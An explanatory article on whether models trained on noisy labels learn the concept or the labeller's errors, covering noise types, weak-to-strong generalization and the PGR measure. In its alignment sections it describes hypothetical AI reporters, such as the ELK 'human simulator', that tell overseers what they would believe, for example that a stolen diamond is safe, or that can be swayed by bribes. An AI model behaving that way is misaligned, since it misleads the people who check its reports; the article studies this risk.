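# Training on noisy labels and testing on cleaner ones: does the model learn the concept or the labelling process?

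## What is the difference between learning a concept and learning how it was labelled?

In supervised learning, a standard way of training a classifier, a model receives labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The labels may come from paid workers, hand-written rules or another model, and all of these sources produce some errors. A model trained on imperfect labels may learn the property that the labeller was trying to record, or it may learn to predict the labels, including the errors. To find out which, researchers often train a model on imperfect labels and then test it on new examples with more reliable labels. They have done this with image classifiers and language models.

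### Two rules that fit the same marks

Suppose a company wants a model that can tell correct answers to mathematics problems from incorrect ones. It collects ten thousand answers from students of mixed ability and pays reviewers by the answer to mark each one "correct" or "incorrect". The reviewers therefore hurry, spending about a minute on each answer. They look at the last line, skim the working, and get most of the marks right.

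A model could match these marks by following a correctness rule, which asks whether an answer is correct, or a reviewer rule, which asks whether a hurried reviewer would mark it correct. Both rules give "yes" for an ordinary right answer and "no" for an answer in which a train travels at minus forty miles an hour. Someone who measured only how often the model agreed with the reviewers would struggle to tell which rule it had learned.

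The *concept* is the property that the labels are meant to record, which in this example is whether an answer is correct. The *labelling process* is whatever produced the labels, including the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Here, it is the reviewers spending a minute on each answer. Each of their marks is a *noisy label*, meaning a label from a process that is sometimes wrong about the concept, although any individual noisy label may be right. If the company later pays a mathematician to spend an hour on each of five hundred answers, her marks are *cleaner labels* because they come from a more reliable process, even though she will occasionally misread a problem.

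How much the two rules differ depends on what mistakes the reviewers make. Here, *y* is the correct mark for an answer *x*, and *ỹ* is the mark the reviewer gave.

- **Random noise** consists of errors that nothing in the example predicts. A reviewer's finger slips and hits the wrong button on 5% of answers, whatever the answers look like. The chance that *ỹ* differs from *y* is the same for every *x*.
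- **Class-dependent noise** has a rate that depends on the true class and on nothing else in the example. Reviewers who give students the benefit of the doubt might fail 2% of right answers and pass 15% of wrong ones, with no pattern to which wrong ones get through.
- **Systematic error** is error that features of the example predict, so that a model can learn it. Reviewers see a full page of tidy algebra with a box around the result, judge that checking it would take too long, and pass it. When such an answer is wrong, its layout predicts the mistaken mark.

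A model that has to predict the mark on a single answer does best by choosing the more likely mark. With finger slips at 5%, a right answer has a 95% chance of being marked "correct", so "correct" is the best prediction. The slips are unpredictable, so the reviewer rule gives the same verdict as the correctness rule even on the answers where a finger slipped. The same is true for the benefit-of-the-doubt reviewers, because a wrong answer still gets "incorrect" 85 times in 100. The two rules therefore agree both where reviewers are right and where they err unpredictably, as long as the errors stay in the minority.

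The reviewer rule and the correctness rule disagree on answers that are tidy but wrong. Suppose 300 of the ten thousand answers are of this kind, and the reviewers mark 240 of them correct. The reviewer rule predicts "correct" for all 300 and matches 240 of the marks, while the correctness rule predicts "incorrect" and matches 60. If the rules agree on every other answer, the reviewer rule matches 180 more marks in total, so it scores 1.8 percentage points higher against the reviewers' marks but 3 points lower against the truth. A company that used held-out reviewer marks to choose between models that had learned these rules would therefore choose the less accurate one.

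If the reviewers passed only 90 of the 300, the best single guess would again be "incorrect", and the two rules would give the same verdicts. The habit would still show in a model that outputs probabilities, because a tidy wrong answer would have a 30% chance of being passed.

Even marks with no mistakes would not fully determine which rule a model learns. Suppose each answer had ten yes-or-no features. That allows 1,024 distinct answers and 2^1024 possible rules for sorting them into correct and incorrect. After error-free marks on 1,000 of those answers, 2^24 rules, or nearly seventeen million, still fit, and they disagree only on the 24 unmarked answers. The training method's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to settle on some rules before others, selects one of them.

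### Christiano's two kinds of generalization

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, drew a version of this distinction in his 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*. He considered a system that labels videos after training on people's labels. Such a system could be a human classifier, which models the person to predict what label they would assign. It could also be a generative model, which captures how descriptions and videos go together in roughly the way a human brain does, and derives the label from that.

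Both systems will output "apple" when shown a video of an apple. Christiano gives an example where they may differ, a video containing only text that offers the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. Some people would take the money, so the human classifier may output "apple" if it predicts people well. The generative model should not, because there is no apple in the video. Threats can have the same effect, as can anything else that influences the labeller without changing whether the video shows an apple. In the mathematics case, the equivalent might be a note in the margin claiming that a professor has already checked the proof.

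Such inputs are rare in an ordinary training set. But a powerful search for the input that the system rates most confidently as an apple will tend to find bribes and tricks, provided the system predicts that a human labeller would be more likely to answer "apple" to them than to a real apple.

Christiano thought the kind of system training would produce depended on what the search for a model favours. A search for the simplest program would tend to find the human classifier, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the generative model. The rough intuition is that a short program can run for any length of time, so it can work out a person's reaction from first principles. In a small circuit, every step of computation adds to its size, and modelling the labeller as well as the video takes extra steps.

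Learning Christiano's generative model is not quite the same as learning the concept, because that model can inherit gaps in human understanding. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an essay on a proposed training method, gives the example of developers who want a dog breed classifier but whose labellers cannot identify every breed. A model that judged dogs exactly as those labellers do could not be bribed, but it would still get some breeds wrong. Systematic error can come from ignorance as well as from haste or manipulation. For example, a reviewer who sincerely believes that 0.999… is less than 1 will mark that question wrongly however much time the company gives him.

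### The human simulator

Six years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the same worry in more detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the vault's machinery through sequences of actions that are often too complicated for people to follow. Its main component is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show next. People then judge whether the predicted footage looks good.

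Some plans produce footage that looks excellent even though the diamond is missing, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering. So the report considers training an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply training answers only for simple scenes, where they can be confident about what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

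Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and names the category a human would use, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer even if the predictor has worked out something different.

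The translator and the simulator give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they match the training answers equally well. On a scene where the tampering is well hidden, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

None of this shows that training would find the simulator, and the report does not claim that it would. The report considers it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer. But it applies a worst-case standard, under which a training method fails if one can describe a plausible situation in which it goes wrong, however unlikely.

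They set labelling mistakes aside in their main argument, but add that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. This holds only for mistakes the simulator can predict, which means systematic errors. A slip of the finger that nothing in the scene predicts adds the same loss to both reporters. The simulator's gain is also only as large as the share of training examples with systematic errors, so a strong enough inductive bias towards translation could outweigh it.

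### Yudkowsky's claim, and the reply to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that models trained on human feedback generally tend to learn the raters' errors. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting powerful AI to kill everyone, he observes that these errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model that learns faithfully from the feedback therefore learns an inaccurate description of what the raters prefer. He attributes this to the environment rather than the particular learning algorithm, because the best predictive explanation of people's answers also predicts their systematic errors.

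A preference for simple rules may help a model ignore messy human errors, but it gives little protection against errors that are compactly describable. If the reviewers' errors can be summed up in a phrase, including them makes the rule only slightly more complex. For example, "correct, or wrong and tidy" is barely longer than "correct".

The claim is hard to dispute as a statement about the best predictor of human ratings, since it follows almost directly from what systematic error means. Using it to forecast what an actual trained model will do requires a further premise, that training arrives at something close to the best predictor. Item 20's conclusion that the outcome is fatal is about a system that perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes what the raters reward. According to item 16 of the same list, even training hard on an exact target does not produce a system that goes on pursuing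 that target in new circumstances. So item 20 is best read as a claim about which rule best predicts the ratings, and it leaves open which rule a given network will learn.

The opposing view appears in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a more hopeful character called Simplicia. Simplicia grants that the argument from systematic error sounds plausible "as philosophy", but denies that it justifies much confidence, because the outcome depends on empirical facts about how deep learning works. She allows that different kinds of system might turn out differently.

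An argument about what happens "in the limit" assumes that training finds the best-fitting program out of all possible programs. Actual training starts from a particular network, changes it in small steps, and usually stops well short of a perfect fit. If the network has already read a great deal of mathematics, it may contain something close to the concept of a correct answer before it is trained on any marks. Then the marks may do little more than connect that concept to the output, and the exception for tidy wrong answers would take further learning.

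The pessimist can fairly reply that a network that has read a great deal of mathematics has probably also read a great deal about hurried, gullible people, and that it does not need superhuman insight to work out that a bribe might sway a labeller. Prior knowledge makes both the concept and the labelling process easy to learn, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone which is easier. The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the experiments, particularly those in which the labelling errors follow a pattern.

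### Where nobody can check

In school mathematics the problem is manageable, because the company can pay the mathematician to find the tidy wrong answers and correct the marks. Clymer (2023) addresses the case where this remedy no longer works. If AI systems exceed human abilities, even the most talented experts may struggle to evaluate what the systems do. Developers might then train a model only on examples that people are highly confident about, and rely on it to generalize well to the rest. The reporter in the vault example was to be trained this way.

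Whether the plan works depends on which rule the model learns. Suppose the company asks it to judge research-level proofs that no reviewer can follow. A model that has learned the concept, and can apply it to such proofs, can judge them better than any reviewer. A model that has learned the labelling process gives the verdict a baffled reviewer would have given, but that verdict would seem trustworthy because the model did well on every question people could check. If the company then used those verdicts to train a second model to write proofs, it would be rewarding the second model for tidiness.

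Good performance on the easy questions is only limited evidence that a model has learned the concept. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, an essay on approaches to AI alignment, points out that a model may predict people's behaviour well without having inferred the values behind it. The essay advises against relying on a component whose important behaviour is not analogous to behaviour that is easy to test. The reviewer rule has this defect, because it gives the right answers wherever reviewers are competent.

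By assumption, the research-level proofs have no cleaner labels to test against. Researchers therefore have to use stand-in tasks that have reliable labels, which they can keep out of the training data.

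## How does the test work, and what should be measured?

The company with the hurried reviewers already has most of what the test requires. It can train a model on the reviewers' marks, set some answers aside, and compare the model's verdicts on those answers with both the reviewers' marks and the mathematician's. In general the test has four steps:

1. Train a model on noisy labels.
2. Take examples that the model has never seen, and collect two labels for each, one from the same noisy process and one from a more reliable process.
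3. Run the model on these held-out examples and count how often it matches each set of labels.
4. Train a second copy of the starting model on cleaner labels and score it on the same examples. This copy is the *clean-trained control*, and its score indicates how well the model could have done with better labels.

The test examples have to be new because a large network can memorize its training labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy case with eight points, two classes and a one-in-four chance that any label is wrong. A classifier that fits one noisy label per point matches 100% of its training labels but only 75% of the true classes. If it were checked only against the training labels, it would seem to copy the labeller perfectly, but it has learned nothing about how the labeller errs. If the labeller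 labelled the eight points again, with new random errors, the classifier would match 62.5% of the new labels on average.

Researchers often collect only the cleaner label in step 2. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes accuracy on clean held-out examples as the typical measure. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) notes that the earlier studies of training on noisy labels all kept some correct labels for testing. Cleaner labels are enough to count a model's mistakes, but researchers also need the noisy label for each test example to find out whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

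That second label costs almost nothing when the labeller is itself a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, the *weak supervisor*, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on true labels as the control. Later researchers adopted the same design, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes. With human labellers the second label costs more, because the company has to pay the reviewers to mark the test answers too. The reviewers should spend the same hurried minute on each test answer as on each training answer, or their marks will come from a different labelling process.

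EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the experiment of Burns and colleagues with the data split into four parts. It trained the supervisor on examples with true labels and the student on examples labelled by the supervisor. It used a third part, also labelled by the supervisor, to decide when to stop training the student, and a fourth, with true labels, for testing. The supervisor needs its own training examples because it would make unusually few mistakes on examples whose answers it had already seen. The stopping set has noisy labels because choosing the stopping point with true labels would pass some information from them to the student, and nobody would have true labels in the situation the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues call stopping based on true labels "cheating" and use it only to analyse what happens during training.

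### Four measures

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of test examples on which the model matches the cleaner label.
- **Noisy agreement** is the share of test examples on which the model matches the label that the noisy process gives.
- **Agreement on label errors** is noisy agreement counted only on the examples that the noisy process got wrong.
- **Performance gap recovered (PGR)** is the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the control's gain over that supervisor.

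*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) illustrates clean accuracy and noisy agreement with eight pictures from a web search for chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that picks out exactly the real chihuahuas has a clean accuracy of 100% and a noisy agreement of 50%.

Burns and colleagues measured the third by splitting the test examples according to whether the supervisor was right, and computing the student's agreement with the supervisor separately on each part. They also introduced PGR:

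PGR = (student − supervisor) / (control − supervisor)

Each term is a score against the cleaner labels. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 89% and the control 95%, the student has recovered 9 of the 15 points between the supervisor and the control, so PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the control has a PGR of 1. If the control scores higher than the supervisor, a student that scores lower than the supervisor has a negative PGR.

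### Three models and a thousand items

Suppose three models are tested on 1,000 items with yes-or-no labels. The noisy process has mislabelled 200 of the items, and the cleaner labels are all correct. The first model has learned the concept and makes no mistakes. The second copies the labelling process exactly. The third errs at random on a fifth of the items, whether or not the noisy label is right.

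| Model | Right on the 800 correctly labelled items | Right on the 200 mislabelled items | Clean accuracy | Noisy agreement | Agreement on label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Copies the labelling process | 800 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Errs at random on a fifth of items | 640 | 160 | 80% | 68% | 20% |

The copying model and the random model tie at 80% clean accuracy, so a researcher with only the cleaner labels could not tell them apart. PGR does not separate them either, because both are exactly as accurate as the labels they learned from, which gives a PGR of 0. As EleutherAI points out, a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor gets a PGR of 0, but a student can also get 0 without imitating perfectly. A student's gain over its labels is the number of label errors it corrects minus the number of new errors it makes. Both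 models gain nothing, but the random model corrects 160 errors and makes 160 new ones, while the copying model does neither.

Agreement on label errors is 100% for the copying model and 20% for the random one, which separates them clearly. The random model reaches 20% without any copying, because with two classes any wrong answer on a mislabelled item matches the wrong label. Agreement should therefore be compared with the model's error rate on correctly labelled items, which is also 20% for the random model but 0% for the copying one. With ten classes, a wrong answer chosen at random would match the wrong label only one time in nine, so the random model's agreement on label errors would be about 2%.

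A model may also share the labeller's mistakes because the same items are hard for both. Burns and colleagues found that students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and took this as a sign that the students imitated some errors. A student that agrees with an 80%-accurate supervisor on more than 80% of examples must share some of its mistakes, but shared difficulty could produce part of that overlap. The control can be used to estimate how much, because it never trained on the supervisor's labels. If the control gives the supervisor's wrong answer on 30% of the label errors and the student does so on 50%, the 20-point difference is better evidence of copying than the 50% alone.

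Agreement on label errors is also measured on fewer items than the other quantities, so its margin of error is wider. Chen and colleagues give a bound showing that, with 1,000 held-out noisy labels, there is at least a 99% chance that a classifier's true agreement with noisy labels is no more than 4.8 percentage points below the measured figure. The same inequality gives a margin of about 11 points for the 200 mislabelled items in the example. If the mathematician re-marks 500 answers and finds that the reviewers got 25 wrong, the margin is about 30 points.

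### The control sets the scale of PGR

PGR can change a lot while the student's score stays the same. A student at 84% with a supervisor at 80% has a PGR of 0.8 if the control reaches 85%, and 0.27 if it reaches 95%. When the control barely beats the supervisor, PGR is the ratio of two tiny numbers. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of its later results because the supervisor, student and control all scored almost perfectly on them, leaving no gap to recover.

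If the student's training changes, the control's should therefore change in the same way. Burns and colleagues tried an extra step for models that predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Before the student saw any preference labels, they trained it further on the text of the replies. This step also improved models trained on true labels, so they applied it to the control too. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the extra step raises the student from 64% to 66% and the control from 70% to 75%. PGR would seem to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 if measured against the old control, but it stays at 0.4 against the new one. In the actual experiment, PGR still rose after the adjustment.

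PGR figures from different experiments may also be computed from different scores. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A student can rank examples well and still put the boundary between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place, so PGR computed from AUC can differ from PGR computed from accuracy. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) defines PGR as the student's reduction in error divided by the control's. This matches the accuracy version if error means the share of wrong answers, but the paper studies models that predict numbers, where error measures how far off the predictions are.

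Even if a control beats the supervisor, the student may not. According to a mathematical analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student trained on such a supervisor's labels can be better or worse than the supervisor, depending on what kind of errors the labels contain. In one example, the supervisor has a large amount of error that the student would filter out and a tiny amount that it would pick up. Weighting supervisors by their raw error would give this one almost no weight, although it would be a good teacher.

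### When the higher score is only arithmetic

Researchers sometimes have a model that scores better against cleaner labels than against noisy ones, and it is tempting to conclude that the model has seen through the errors. Usually the difference requires no such explanation. Let *A* be the model's clean accuracy and *r* the noise rate, meaning the share of noisy labels that are wrong. With two classes, the model matches the noisy label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, then

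noisy agreement = *A*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *A*)*r*

A model with 95% clean accuracy, tested on labels with 20% noise, agrees with those labels 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77). Its score rises by 18 points when the researcher switches to cleaner labels, even though the model is unchanged. The rise is *r*(2*A* − 1), where *r* is the noise rate and *A* is the clean accuracy, so any model with clean accuracy above 50% will show one. A model with 60% clean accuracy would score 56% on the noisy labels, 4 points lower. The researcher still needs to explain how a model trained on labels that are 80% accurate could reach 95% clean accuracy.

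Toner and Storkey derive the version for any number of classes, for noise that is equally likely to turn any class into any other. With *c* classes,

noisy error = clean error × (1 − *cr*/(*c* − 1)) + *r*

They checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by giving 36% of the images a wrong label. During training, they plotted the network's accuracy on the noisy labels against its accuracy on the clean ones, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. On that line, a network that reads every digit correctly scores 64% on the noisy labels.

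The independence assumption can fail, and the failures are informative for this test. If a model tends to err where the labels are wrong, its noisy agreement will be higher than the formula predicts. Toner and Storkey account for this by adding the covariance between the model's accuracy on an example and the noise rate there. Suppose the model with 95% clean accuracy makes 50 mistakes on the 1,000 items, and all 50 match the labeller's mistakes. Its noisy agreement is then 85% instead of 77%, and its agreement on label errors is 25% instead of 5%. Clean accuracy alone would not distinguish this model from one whose mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's.

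For binary labels there is also an exact relation that holds whether or not the errors are independent. On correctly labelled items, clean accuracy and noisy agreement count the same matches. On mislabelled items, the model must match either the cleaner label or the noisy one. If *b* is agreement on label errors, then

clean accuracy − noisy agreement = *r*(1 − 2*b*)

On a binary task, a model scores higher on the cleaner labels than on the noisy ones whenever it reproduces fewer than half of the label errors. When a student's clean accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor, Burns and colleagues say that it fits the concept better than it fits the labels it trained on. That description is fair, but such a student could still be reproducing 40% of the supervisor's mistakes.

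A similar calculation works for models that output numbers. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical study of small networks (students) that learn from other networks (teachers), measures how far the student is from its teacher and how far it is from the truth. The difference between these two errors equals the teacher's error plus a correction, which depends on whether the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the correction is zero and the difference equals the teacher's error.

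### Doing without the cleaner labels

If the formula for independent errors holds, a researcher who knows the noise rate can use it to calculate clean accuracy from noisy agreement. For example, 77% agreement with labels that have 20% noise implies a clean accuracy of 95%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, proposed using cheap labels in roughly this way and found that, for realistic error rates, surprisingly few are needed to replace one perfect label. Under the formula, replacing each perfect label takes about 1.7 labels with 5% noise when the classifier is 90% accurate, and about ten labels with 20% noise when it is 95% accurate.

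This saves money when the only aim is to estimate accuracy, but it cannot show whether a model has learned the labelling process, because it assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labeller's. Without that assumption, the same noisy score is compatible with very different clean accuracies. If 20% of the noisy labels are wrong and a model disagrees with 23% of all the labels, its clean accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. It is 97% if the model corrected every label error and got another 3% of the examples wrong, and 57% if it reproduced every label error and got another 23% wrong.

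Noisy test labels can also make a worse model score highest. Toner and Storkey proved that the model with the best score on noisy labels is guaranteed to have the best score on clean ones, for any task and models, only when the noise is not too severe and affects all examples and all wrong classes equally. They fitted decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to labels that had a 42% chance of switching to one particular class. The tree depth that scored best on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

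Toner and Storkey found that using noisy labels to decide when to stop training neural networks worked much better than their theory led them to expect. They compared this with using clean labels across ten noisy datasets and six training objectives. In 93% of the combinations, the noisy-label method did better or the two results were within each other's uncertainty. The main condition was that the true class remained the most likely label for every example. As soon as they added enough noise to break this condition, the results of the two methods diverged. Systematic error can break it even when the overall noise rate is low. For example, if reviewers pass most wrong answers that look tidy, the most likely mark for those answers is the wrong one.

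Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when the filters were trained on those labels. They consider such labels appropriate for training filters but problematic for evaluating them. If a user mislabels a message and the filter classifies it correctly, a test against the user's labels counts the filter's answer as an error.

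### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the 200 label errors are random, like the reviewers' slips of the finger. A model that has learned the concept scores 100% clean accuracy, 80% noisy agreement and 0% agreement on label errors. A model that has learned the labelling process perfectly, and gives the most likely mark for each answer, gets the same three scores, because the most likely mark is always the correct one. If an experimenter adds random noise and finds that the model is more accurate than its training labels, this shows that the model did not simply memorize them, but not whether it learned the concept or the labelling process.

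An output of 80% confidence doesn't show whether a model has learned to predict the marks or to identify right answers, because we would expect it in both cases. A model predicting the marks should give a right answer only an 80% chance of being marked "correct". But training on those marks also lowers the confidence of a model that identifies right answers, because it incurs a large loss whenever it makes a confident prediction and the mark is wrong.

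Class-dependent noise gives a small opening on borderline items. Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, write the chance that an example has a positive noisy label as

(1 − *γ*₁ − *γ*₀)*p* + *γ*₀

where *p* is the chance that the true label is positive, *γ*₁ is the rate at which positives become negatives, and *γ*₀ is the rate at which negatives become positives. For the benefit-of-the-doubt reviewers these rates are 2% and 15%. An answer that looks 45% likely to be right then has a 52% chance of being marked "correct". The best prediction of the mark is "correct", while the best prediction of the truth is "incorrect". This happens only for answers whose chance of being right is between about 42% and 50%, so a test set with few doubtful answers would hardly show it. Gish and colleagues correct for it by moving the cutoff.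 Here, the model should call an answer right only if it gives the mark "correct" a probability above 56.5%.

Systematic error produces much larger differences. If all 200 mislabelled items are tidy wrong answers, and the reviewers pass every answer of that kind, a model that learned the concept would still score 100%, 80% and 0%, while one that learned the labelling process would now score 80%, 100% and 100%.

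Most real labels contain a mixture of systematic and random errors. Suppose 80 of the 200 errors are tidy wrong answers, which the reviewers always pass, and the other 120 are random slips. A model that has learned the labelling process perfectly reproduces the 80 but not the 120, because it cannot predict random slips. Its clean accuracy is 92%, its noisy agreement is 88%, and its agreement on label errors is 40%. It appears to have learned the concept, because it is 12 points more accurate than its training labels and scores higher on the cleaner labels than on the noisy ones.

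Only the 80 tidy wrong answers can distinguish the two hypotheses, and a random sample of 500 answers would contain about 40 of them. The mathematician could find more in the same time by marking tidy answers that the reviewers had passed.

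## Why can a model be more accurate than its training labels?

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, as Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) show in *Who Said What*. They changed about half of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to wrong digits and trained a small network on the result. The network misclassified only 2.29% of new images.

A model can be more accurate than its training labels because it fits one rule to many labels, and errors without a pattern tend to cancel out. Suppose a hundred students hand in the same correct proof, and reviewers accidentally mark twenty of the copies incorrect. The copies are identical, so a rule has to label them all the same way. The label "correct" fits best because it matches eighty of the marks. A model that learns this rule is right about all hundred proofs, although only 80% of its training labels were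 accurate.

### Random noise and the best guess

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, given everything about it that a model could use, and let *r* be the chance that its mark flips. An answer gets the mark "correct" if it is right and the mark does not flip, or if it is wrong and the mark does flip. The chance of this is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Subtracting one half and collecting terms gives

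noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½)

When *r* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*r* is positive, so the noisy probability is above one half exactly when *p* is. The best predictor of the marks and the best predictor of the truth therefore classify the same answers as correct. When *r* is one half, the factor is zero and the marks carry no information. When *r* is above one half, the factor is negative, and the best prediction of the mark is the opposite of the best prediction of the truth.

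Noise does make the right guess harder to find. If 20% of marks flip at random, an answer that is 90% likely to be right has a 74% chance of being marked correct, so its distance from one half shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call the ratio of the noisy distance to the original one the *relative signal strength*. Here it is 0.6, and for two classes with a fraction *r* of labels flipped at random, it is always 1 − 2*r*. In their bound on a model's error, the part due to limited data is proportional to 1/(*s*√*n*), where *s* is the signal strength and *n* the number of labels. Keeping that part constant takes 1/*s*² times as many labels as without noise, which is about 2.8 times at 20% noise and 100 times at 45%. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can do much better than one that ignores the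 noise and fits the labels as they are.

With more than two classes, the tolerable noise rate is higher. In *symmetric noise*, a model of label errors that Zhu and colleagues credit to Angluin and Laird (1988), a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If there are *K* classes and *p*ₖ is the chance that the true class is *k*, the chance that the label reads *k* is

(1 − *Kr*/(*K* − 1))*p*ₖ + *r*/(*K* − 1)

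This rises with *p*ₖ as long as *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, so the class most likely to be true is also the most likely label. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong, an image of a seven still gets the label "seven" 20% of the time, while each of the other nine digits comes up about 9% of the time. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that a neural network reaches the best possible accuracy below this limit if its estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true values as the training data grow. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with two and ten classes, accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the noise reached this limit, and then fell sharply.

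### Class-dependent noise moves the threshold

When the two classes flip at different rates, the most likely mark and the most likely truth can come apart on doubtful answers, as they did for the benefit-of-the-doubt reviewers. Let *γ*₁ and *γ*₀ again be the rates at which positives and negatives flip. Setting the noisy probability from the formula of Gish and colleagues equal to one half and solving for *p* gives the clean probability at which the model changes its verdict:

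*p* = (½ − *γ*₀)/(1 − *γ*₁ − *γ*₀)

Suppose the company hires strict reviewers who fail 40% of right answers and never pass a wrong one. Then *γ*₁ is 0.4, *γ*₀ is 0, and the changeover comes at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If a model perfectly predicts the probability that these reviewers will mark an answer "correct", and says "correct" only when that probability is above 0.5, it will reject every answer that is less than 83% likely to be right.

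The table works this through for 1,000 answers of three kinds.

| Number of answers | Chance of being right | Chance of the mark "correct" | Verdict with cut-off 0.5 | Verdict with cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 57% | correct | correct |
| 300 | 70% | 42% | incorrect | correct |
| 300 | 10% | 6% | incorrect | incorrect |

On average, 620 of these answers are right and the reviewers fail 248 of those, so their marks are 75.2% accurate. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model is 74% accurate, slightly worse than the marks. A control with accurate probabilities from clean labels would reach 86%, so the model's PGR is about −0.1. The PGR is negative even though the model predicts exactly how likely the reviewers are to pass each answer.

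The noise has not harmed the model's ranking of the answers. The noisy probability rises with the clean one whenever *γ*₁ + *γ*₀ is below 1, so both put the answers in the same order. AUC depends only on that order, so the model's AUC against the cleaner labels equals the control's. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises its accuracy to 86% as well. An answer that is exactly 50% likely to be right has a noisy probability of 0.3. To find that cut-off, the researcher must know the two flip rates or estimate them, for instance from a small set of cleaner labels.

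Low accuracy with a high AUC is a sign that the cut-off is in the wrong place. Reporting AUC alone would hide that the model, with its current cut-off, rejects 300 answers, most of them right. Neither remedy works against systematic error, which can change the ranking itself by scoring tidy wrong answers above untidy right ones.

How much damage the shift does depends on how many examples are doubtful. Priebe and colleagues quote a result of Lugosi (1992) in which unequal flip rates *α* and *β*, both below one half, multiply the best achievable error by

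1 + 2|*α* − *β*|/(1 − 2 max(*α*, *β*))

For the strict reviewers the factor is 5, which is best read as an upper limit. An answer just below the 83% line is right about five times as often as it is wrong, so rejecting it is about five times as likely to be a mistake as accepting it. In the table the error rises only from 14% to 26%, because most answers are further from the line. If every answer were clearly right or clearly wrong, the shift would do no harm, since the reviewers would still pass 60% of the right ones.

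Many image collections are close to this clear-cut case. Priebe and colleagues changed each label in MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the next of the ten classes with a fixed probability. This noise is class-dependent, with only one possible wrong label per class, so the limit is one half instead of 90%. They report that ordinary image networks could reach this limit.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

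Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how far this tolerance goes in practice. In earlier studies, corrupting more labels also left fewer correct ones, which mixed two effects. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept the number of clean labels fixed and, for each clean example, added some number of examples with labels drawn uniformly at random. They then tested the trained networks on images with clean labels.

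With 100 random labels per clean one, a four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, reached 91% accuracy on MNIST. Because a random digit is right one time in ten, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. The noise rate was about 89%, just inside the 90% limit. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels per clean one had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of images. The network's design mattered, since a perceptron, the simplest kind tested, reached only 40% on MNIST at the highest noise level.

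Each image appeared in the diluted sets once with its correct label and repeatedly with random ones. A network might therefore have succeeded by averaging the labels of each image. To check, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST examples and drew the randomly labelled ones either from those same images or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially identical, so the network must be averaging labels across different images of the same digit.

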